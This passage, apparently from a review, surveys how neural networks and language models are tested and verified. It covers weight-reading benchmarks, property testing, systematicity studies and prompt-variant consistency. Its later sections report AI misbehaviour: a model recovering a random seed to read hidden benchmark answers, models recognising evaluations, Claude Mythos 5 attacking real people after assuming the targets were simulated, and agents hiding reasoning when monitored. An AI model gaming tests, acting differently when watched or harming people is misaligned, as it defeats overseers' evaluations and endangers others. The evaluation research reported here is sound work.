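Two benchmarks cover a wider range of tasks. One of them, *WeightBench* (Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi, 2026), has 42 tasks, scored from 0 to 1. Models were best at reading small networks and writing new ones. For reading, GPT-6.1 Sol scored 0.93 and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 0.74. The models were poor at telling an impossible edit from a merely difficult one. The three Claude models scored about 0.5, roughly the score expected from guessing, and GPT-6.1 Sol scored 0.26. All these figures are lower bounds, because every run that an automatic audit flagged counts as 0 until a person reviews it.

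WEBench is larger and separates its tasks by what determines the right answer. In *Generalization, Explainability and Limitation of Weight-Space Programming*, Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani (2026) let Astra write analysis programs and run each network at most 50 times. Astra passed 1,218 of 1,461 attempts overall. It passed all 448 attempts at tasks where the weights alone determined the answer, but only 514 of 742 where the answer depended on how a network behaves on real data that Astra could not see.

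Some of the 448 successes were proofs. In one task, Astra had to decide whether two ReLU networks agree on every input whose 16 coordinates lie between −1 and 1, and support its answer with a checkable certificate or an input where they differ. If the networks agreed, sampling inputs could not have proved it. In another task, a recurrent network's outputs took as many as 10¹³ steps to repeat. Astra read the period of each internal counter from the weights and calculated the exact answer without running the network.

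Two tasks about merging classifiers show the value of proving a plausible interpretation of a network. In both, Astra simplified the problem by treating certain ReLU units as linear, which is valid only if their inputs are never negative. In the first task, Astra proved that no photograph could make these inputs negative, because the features entering the units and the units' weights and biases were all nonnegative. All 70 attempts passed. In the second task, Astra merged units on the same assumption without checking it, and tested the merged network on artificial images that didn't expose the error. The researchers had also trained the unused units to look active. As they strengthened this training, successes fell from 10 out of 10 attempts to 2 out of 10.

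Newer models make fewer of these mistakes. Astra had solved 13 of 30 problems chosen from those where it had done worst, and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, solved 29 of them. Choosing Astra's worst problems exaggerates the improvement somewhat.

A language model can also give the right answer without working out what the network computes. In early versions of some tasks, Astra tried to recover the seed of the random number generator that had set the network's starting weights, and it succeeded 15 times. In one case it then regenerated those weights and read off the hidden answers. Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani excluded these attempts and rebuilt the tasks.

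### Reading a sample of the weights

It is possible to read only a few of a network's weights and still have a guarantee, though a weaker one than a proof. Czumaj and Sohler (2025), in *Property Testing of Computational Networks*, studied networks with n inputs that are each 0 or 1, one layer of m ReLUs, and weights between −1 and 1. The network answers 1 if

Σⱼ wⱼ · ReLU(Σᵢ aᵢⱼxᵢ) > 0

and 0 otherwise. Their main example of a specification is that the answer is always 0. Checking this exactly is NP-hard.

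A *property tester* looks up individual weights. It must accept any correct network, and reject any network that is *far* from correct, with a probability of at least 2/3 in each case. Repeating the test and taking the majority verdict raises both probabilities. A network is far from correct if, however someone changes up to a fraction ε of the weights in each layer, it still errs on more than a fraction δ of all inputs.

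The tester picks a few inputs and a few ReLUs at random and reads only the weights that connect them to each other and to the output. It then runs this small network on every setting of the chosen inputs, with a small correction at the output to allow for sampling error, and rejects the full network if any output is 1. A network that is far from correct has at least one input for which the sum above is very large, and a sum that large can usually be detected from a sample. A correct network outputs 0 even when all the inputs outside the sample are 0, and with high probability it still does when only a random selection of its ReLUs is kept.

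The number of weights the tester reads doesn't depend on the size of the network, but it grows roughly as 1/ε⁶. For ε = 0.1 that is a million before the other factors, so the tester saves work only on very large networks. For some networks that are far from correct, finding an error by testing random inputs would take exponentially many runs, while the property tester detects the fault from the weights it samples.

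However, the tester can miss a fault that involves only a few weights. Consider a very wide network in which every weight is 0 except along one path, which carries the first input through a single ReLU to the output. This network wrongly outputs 1 on half of all inputs. Changing one weight would correct it, so it counts as close to a correct network, and the tester will probably accept it because its sample is unlikely to include that ReLU. A single extra unit also spoiled the maximum network, so the tester could easily miss a hidden fault of that kind.

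The tester can also miss a fault that affects few inputs. Under the theorem, δ can be as small as e^(−n/16). For n = 160 this is about 0.005%, which still permits about 7 × 10⁴³ wrong answers. All inputs count equally toward δ. Czumaj and Sohler proved that if errors must instead be rare under an unknown distribution of inputs, the number of queries must grow almost in proportion to n.

### Turning a reading into a proof

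To turn a reading into a verified claim, one first writes it as a program that gives a definite output for every input. One then states the domain and proves that the network and the program agree throughout it. If the program is itself a network g, and f is the network under study, Czumaj and Sohler note that the two agree everywhere exactly when

ReLU(f − g) + ReLU(g − f)

is always 0. If f is larger than g on some input, the first term is positive, and if g is larger, the second is. An exact verifier, or on a small domain a run of every input, can settle whether the sum is ever positive. If a trained network matches the program only approximately, one can instead prove a limit on the difference, as Wu and colleagues did for their idealised networks.

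A language model can supply the program even if it often misreads the weights, because checking a wrong program against the network produces a counterexample. For example, if a program for the Whac-A-Mole network left out the hitting action, a complete search would find a position where the program and the network choose different moves.

Proving that a network matches a program doesn't show that either does what people wanted. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote a Breakout network that scored only 1 point. Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 translated that network into Python too, and their programs matched it in every state tested, reproducing its mistakes.

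## Large language models, for which tests are the main evidence

Anyone can judge a network that plays Breakout by its score, but nobody has written down what a large language model should output for every prompt. For most of the model's uses, there is therefore no statement of correct behaviour to prove, however well someone can read the weights.

### What a proof would need

*From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues, 2026) describes the general task as showing that a model's output has a certain property for every prompt in a domain. If the domain is every prompt up to some length, its size grows exponentially with that length. GPT-2's vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷ ten-token prompts. In the worst case, a verifier that can only run the model has to try nearly all of them. To do better, a verifier needs a domain that a short rule describes,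 such as all correctly nested strings of brackets, and it has to reason from the model's structure.

That reasoning still takes a great deal of computation. The winning verifier of the 2026 competition left many queries about two tiny vision transformers undecided, and Somani's proof covers only one small circuit in a model the size of GPT-2. Even a small open model such as Qwen3.8-27B has about 200 times as many parameters.

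Agarwal and colleagues took a step towards larger proofs by translating a one-layer transformer into a weighted automaton. This is a finite automaton with a number on every transition, and algorithms already exist for comparing such machines and checking their properties. The first part of the translation is exact. A recurrent network can compute attention's weighted average by keeping only the average so far, A, and the total weight so far, W. On reading a vector v with attention score s, it replaces A by

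(W·A + eˢ·v) / (W + eˢ)

and W by W + eˢ. (The paper's formulas divide by the total weight once more at the end, which is a slip.) The second part only approximates the recurrent network. It builds the automaton from a table of the network's outputs, with a row for every string up to a chosen length. With GPT-2's vocabulary, strings of up to two tokens already need 2.5 billion rows. The paper also describes a way to test, from samples of a model's output, whether some weighted automaton produces nearly the same distribution. That result comes with a confidence level, so it is statistical evidence about the model and not an exact proof.

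A faster verifier would still need a specification. To specify a good summary, someone would have to define, for every possible document, which statements are accurate and which omissions matter. Two good summaries of the same document might have no sentence in common. A few requirements are precise enough to prove, such as never including a particular password in a reply, but they cover little of what people want from a model.

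Sometimes one can check a model's answer instead of the model itself. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) lists a Lean proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis among recent advances. But confirming a proof does not show whether the model that wrote it will get its next answer right. The paper is about how often leading models fail at much easier tasks, such as counting how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them.

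### A perfect score in an invented language

People can easily read too much into a test score, even when the network is small and the task is precisely defined. In 1988, the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn argued that anyone who understands "John saw Mary" also understands "Mary saw John", and that neural networks don't explain why. Lake and Baroni (2023) reported in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network* that a standard transformer could acquire systematic generalisation, the ability to recombine known parts in new ways.

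They first tested 25 people. Each participant studied 14 instructions in an invented language, each paired with a row of coloured circles, and then gave the circles for 10 new instructions. Some of the words stood for colours, and three others worked like functions. With English words in place of the invented ones, the functions were:

- "red thrice" means red, red, red.
- "red after blue" means blue, red.
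- "red surround blue" means red, blue, red.

One colour word appeared only on its own in the study examples, so participants had to combine it with the functions for the first time in the test. They gave exactly the right row 80.7% of the time.

The transformer received the study examples and the new instruction as a single input. Lake and Baroni had trained it on a long series of such tasks, each with its own randomly generated rules, and froze its weights before the test. The network from their best training run got every instruction right when it gave its most probable answer. When they sampled its answers according to the probabilities it assigned them, it was right 82.4% of the time, close to the human figure. They concluded that they had met Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge.

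In *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026) kept the study examples and changed the test instructions. They used a version of the network that Lake and Baroni had trained only on correct answers, so its mistakes could not have been learned from human ones. They generated 100 new instructions at random and tried each with every pairing of words and colours. The network got 51 instructions right with every pairing, 24 with only some pairings and 25 with none.

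One failure was on "red surround blue after blue thrice", where blue is the colour that had appeared only on its own. The right answer is blue, blue, blue, red, blue, red. The network gave it for only 46% of the pairings, or 70% counting answers that group the words differently. It did not have this problem with "blue surround blue after blue thrice", an instruction from the original test. Its accuracy also depended on which colour had been held back, with 62% right for green and 16% for yellow. Shuffling the study examples, which does not change what the words mean, raised the overall figure from 46% to 64%.

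The network also failed just outside the range of its training, in which every function produced two to eight circles. It could not learn a word meaning "repeat nine times", or even one meaning "repeat once", which changes nothing. When Goodale and Mascarenhas trained a new network without any functions that produce four circles, it could not reliably learn "four times", although it had trained on both shorter and longer outputs.

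Willkomm, Woydt and colleagues (2026) trained their own copy of the network and gave it the first eight circles of a longer answer (*Recombination without composition leads to systematic limits of meta-learned neural networks*). It stopped there with a probability of at least 98%, so it had apparently learned a maximum length along with the rules. This explains the failure at nine repetitions but not the one at a single repetition.

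Willkomm and colleagues' copy scored 95.2% on the 2,000 validation instructions that Lake and Baroni had released, and the team also examined why those instructions were so easy. The instructions come from 200 invented languages. In 178 of these, the three functions had forms that had already occurred together in training, and only one language contained a new form. Most of the test therefore required the network to attach new words to familiar patterns. Two of the researchers, Woydt and Wüst, had already argued in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy* (2025) that such networks succeed only in a very narrow setting, if at all.

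### Whether people are any more systematic

One reply is that people make mistakes too. Lake and Baroni claimed only that their network was *human-like*, and their participants got about a fifth of the instructions wrong. People and the network also made some of the same kinds of errors, such as translating each word into exactly one circle, as if the language had no functions. Critics have long argued that human thought may be less rule-like than Fodor and Pylyshyn supposed.

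Goodale and Mascarenhas answer that people can have an ability and sometimes fail to use it. Someone who has had a bad experience with a man called Bill might stumble over a sentence about Bill even though they have the grammar to understand it. They also say that Fodor and Pylyshyn were asking for an explanation, and that similar human and machine scores cannot provide one. Suppose a language has only four sentences, made from two names and one verb. A stored list of the four would reproduce the language perfectly, but it would not explain why every speaker knows all four sentences and no speaker knows just three.

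Goodale and Mascarenhas add that Lake and Baroni tested people on only a handful of instructions, so nobody knows how people would do on the new ones. They strongly suspect that people would do better, and they expect that anyone who had learned to repeat a colour three and five times could also repeat it four times. This is a plausible guess, but no one has yet run the experiment.

The comparison with people matters if the network is meant to model human thought, but it is irrelevant to whether the network learned the rules of the language, because those rules are the same for yellow and green.

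### Four versions of an easy question

*Humanity's First Exam* applies a similar check to current language models. It has 136 easy questions, each in four versions that differ in details such as names, word order or picture layout. The task stays the same across versions, but the correct answer may change. Kelly and colleagues ran each of the 544 prompts six times on 18 models and used the results to estimate how often a model would be right once, four times in a row on one prompt, and four times in a row on all four versions.

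| Model | One run | Four runs of one prompt | Four runs of all four versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 95.8% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 95.6% | 85.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 94.9% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 93.8% | 80.5% |

The measure in the last column, which averages 86%, is strict. If a model is right in five of its six runs on a prompt, the chance that four runs chosen from the six are all right is one in three. A single mistake in 24 runs therefore reduces the score for that question to a third.

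Even so, the scores are higher than they would be if mistakes were spread randomly across runs. A model with an independent 97% chance of being right in each run would answer correctly in all 16 runs only 61% of the time. The leading models do better because their mistakes are concentrated in particular prompts. GPT-6.2 Astra gave 73 wrong answers in 3,264 runs, most of them on about 11 prompts that it got wrong nearly every time. Someone who had tried only the other versions of the question would rarely have found these weaknesses by repeating the same prompt.

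The variants do give some evidence about mechanism. When one of the 12 best models failed on a question, it usually failed on only one version and was right in all six runs of the other three. A model that could not count objects at all would fail every version of a counting question, so these models can evidently do the task, but whether they succeed depends on some detail that should be irrelevant. This rules out the most natural interpretation of a 97% score, that the model has a general method for such questions and applies it regardless of the details.

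It leaves open what the model does instead. A version may differ from the others in several ways, so a failure does not show which detail caused it. On one question about spatial relations, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same version. The models made 78 errors in 108 runs on that version and 11 in 324 on the other three combined. The models may share a weakness, even though they come from three companies, or that version may be harder. Kelly and colleagues' human volunteers answered only the original version of each question, so their results can't show which explanation is right.

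Other patterns in the errors give better hints. In 8% of wrong answers, the model solved the well-known form of a puzzle or accepted a false premise instead of reading the detail that had changed, which suggests it was relying on memory. Extra reasoning raised Gemini 4 Carbon's score on mathematical and symbolic questions from 55% to 98%, but raised its score on picture-reading questions only from 67% to 70%. Perhaps many visual mistakes occur as the model takes in the picture, before it begins to reason. Both explanations are inferences from outputs, and neither identifies the computation involved.

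These percentages also don't estimate how often the models fail in everyday use, because Kelly and colleagues kept only prompts on which at least one of several older models had failed. They also dropped questions that fewer than three of four volunteers could answer, and the volunteers were still wrong 9% of the time on the rest. Nobody has measured how consistent people are across all four versions.

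### When a model suspects a test

Any inference from a test to everyday use assumes that the system behaves the same way in both. Ordinary software can rarely recognise a test, but a language model can often detect signs of one, such as an artificial scenario. Whether the model classifies its input as a likely test then works like an extra input. If it does so in nearly every test but not in ordinary use, the tests cover the wrong part of the domain.

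The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests models before their release. In 96% of runs in one of these tests, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

A model can suspect that it is being tested without acting on the suspicion. But suppose a model passes 10,000 tests and raises the possibility that it is being tested in 9,600 of them. If suspicion can change its behaviour, only the other 400 runs are evidence of how it behaves without suspicion. By the 3/N rule, the upper bound on its failure rate then rises from 0.03% to 0.75%. Even this higher bound assumes that the 400 runs resemble ordinary use and that the model had no unstated suspicions in them.

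Researchers can look inside a model for unspoken suspicions that it is being tested. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses Anthropic's audit of Mythos 5.2, which used interpretability tools to examine the model's internal state. In 43% of the audit's transcripts, a judge found that the model had treated the situation as a test and that this had shaped a concrete choice. The figure for Claude Opus 5.5 was 36%. According to cheema, Anthropic says little or nothing about how much the model's behaviour changed, or in which direction.

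The change can be for the worse. During an AISI cybersecurity test in July 2026, an earlier model, Claude Mythos 5, tried to attack real people who had no part in the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulations. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people.

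Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model's reasoning describes the setting as simulated. A pass calls for more caution, since a model may behave well because it suspects it is being tested. The most direct way to find out is to run the same task with and without the clue that it is a test. According to 凤凰网, OpenAI made a similar comparison and found that its AI agents wrote down much less of their reasoning when told they were being monitored.

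### What tests can do that proofs cannot

Despite these weaknesses, researchers can use behavioural tests to answer questions that they cannot answer with current proofs. The tests work on any system that someone can run, even if its weights are secret. They also measure the system as people use it, including its rounding, software and tools.

Tests can also assess qualities that nobody knows how to define formally. Cherep, Singh and Maes (2026), in *Position*, imagine two negotiators who win the same discount for a client, one by persuasion and the other by threats. Someone who reads the transcripts can tell them apart without a mathematical definition of intimidation. The paper argues that evaluators should examine what AI agents do as well as whether they succeed.

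It also gives a precise account of when a score is not enough. Let M be the score and φ the quality one cares about. If two agents can have the same M but different φ, then M does not *identify* φ. For example, two coding agents may each edit a program so that it passes every available test, one by fixing the underlying fault and the other by writing in the expected answers for the tested cases. Both programs meet the precise specification "all tests pass", but reading the edits shows the difference.

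The same problem arises with physical machines. Cherep and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Seyde and others in which controllers that could only switch a motor fully on or off scored as well as ordinary ones in simulation. Such abrupt switching can damage real hardware, but the score did not reflect this risk.

Under their definition, an ideal behavioural test gives different results for any two agents that differ in φ. This is a very strong requirement because it covers every possible agent. The lower bounds on input-output certificates show how many examples it can take to exclude every alternative, even for a task as simple as checking sums. In practice, a test can distinguish only the alternatives that its designer thought of or that a search happened to find.

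### Tests that exclude more explanations

A test can exclude many more alternative explanations if it changes a single factor and keeps everything else the same. Cherep and colleagues describe a system that intercepts web pages on their way to a shopping agent and alters one feature, such as a price or a rating. If the agent then buys something else, the cause must be either the altered feature or random variation between runs. The agents were far more sensitive than human shoppers to every feature tested.

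Willkomm and colleagues used a similar control. They tested a transformer on a task that required two rules in succession, and on each rule separately. It could apply each rule alone but failed when it had to combine them, so an inability to apply either rule could not explain the failure.

A second approach is to hold back a whole kind of structure from training. Random held-out examples mostly repeat the patterns in the training data, as they did in 178 of Lake and Baroni's 200 languages. Goodale and Mascarenhas learned more by leaving out every function with four circles and then testing for those functions. This is much harder with a commercial language model, because outsiders rarely know what it was trained on. Kelly and colleagues wrote 544 new prompts and have kept 432 of them private. A model's training data is therefore less likely to include the questions, but it may still include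 the same patterns.

Evaluators can also search for counterexamples. Goodale and Mascarenhas tested 100 random instructions and found 49 that the network did not always get right, then narrowed one failure down to a pair of nearly identical instructions. One confirmed counterexample refutes the claim that a network always follows a rule, but an unsuccessful search supports that claim only to the extent that the search was likely to find a failure if there was one.

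A search for failures can't be used to estimate how common they are, because it favours inputs that cause them. That estimate needs a separate random sample, which for a language model has to resemble ordinary use closely enough that it contains no sign of a test.
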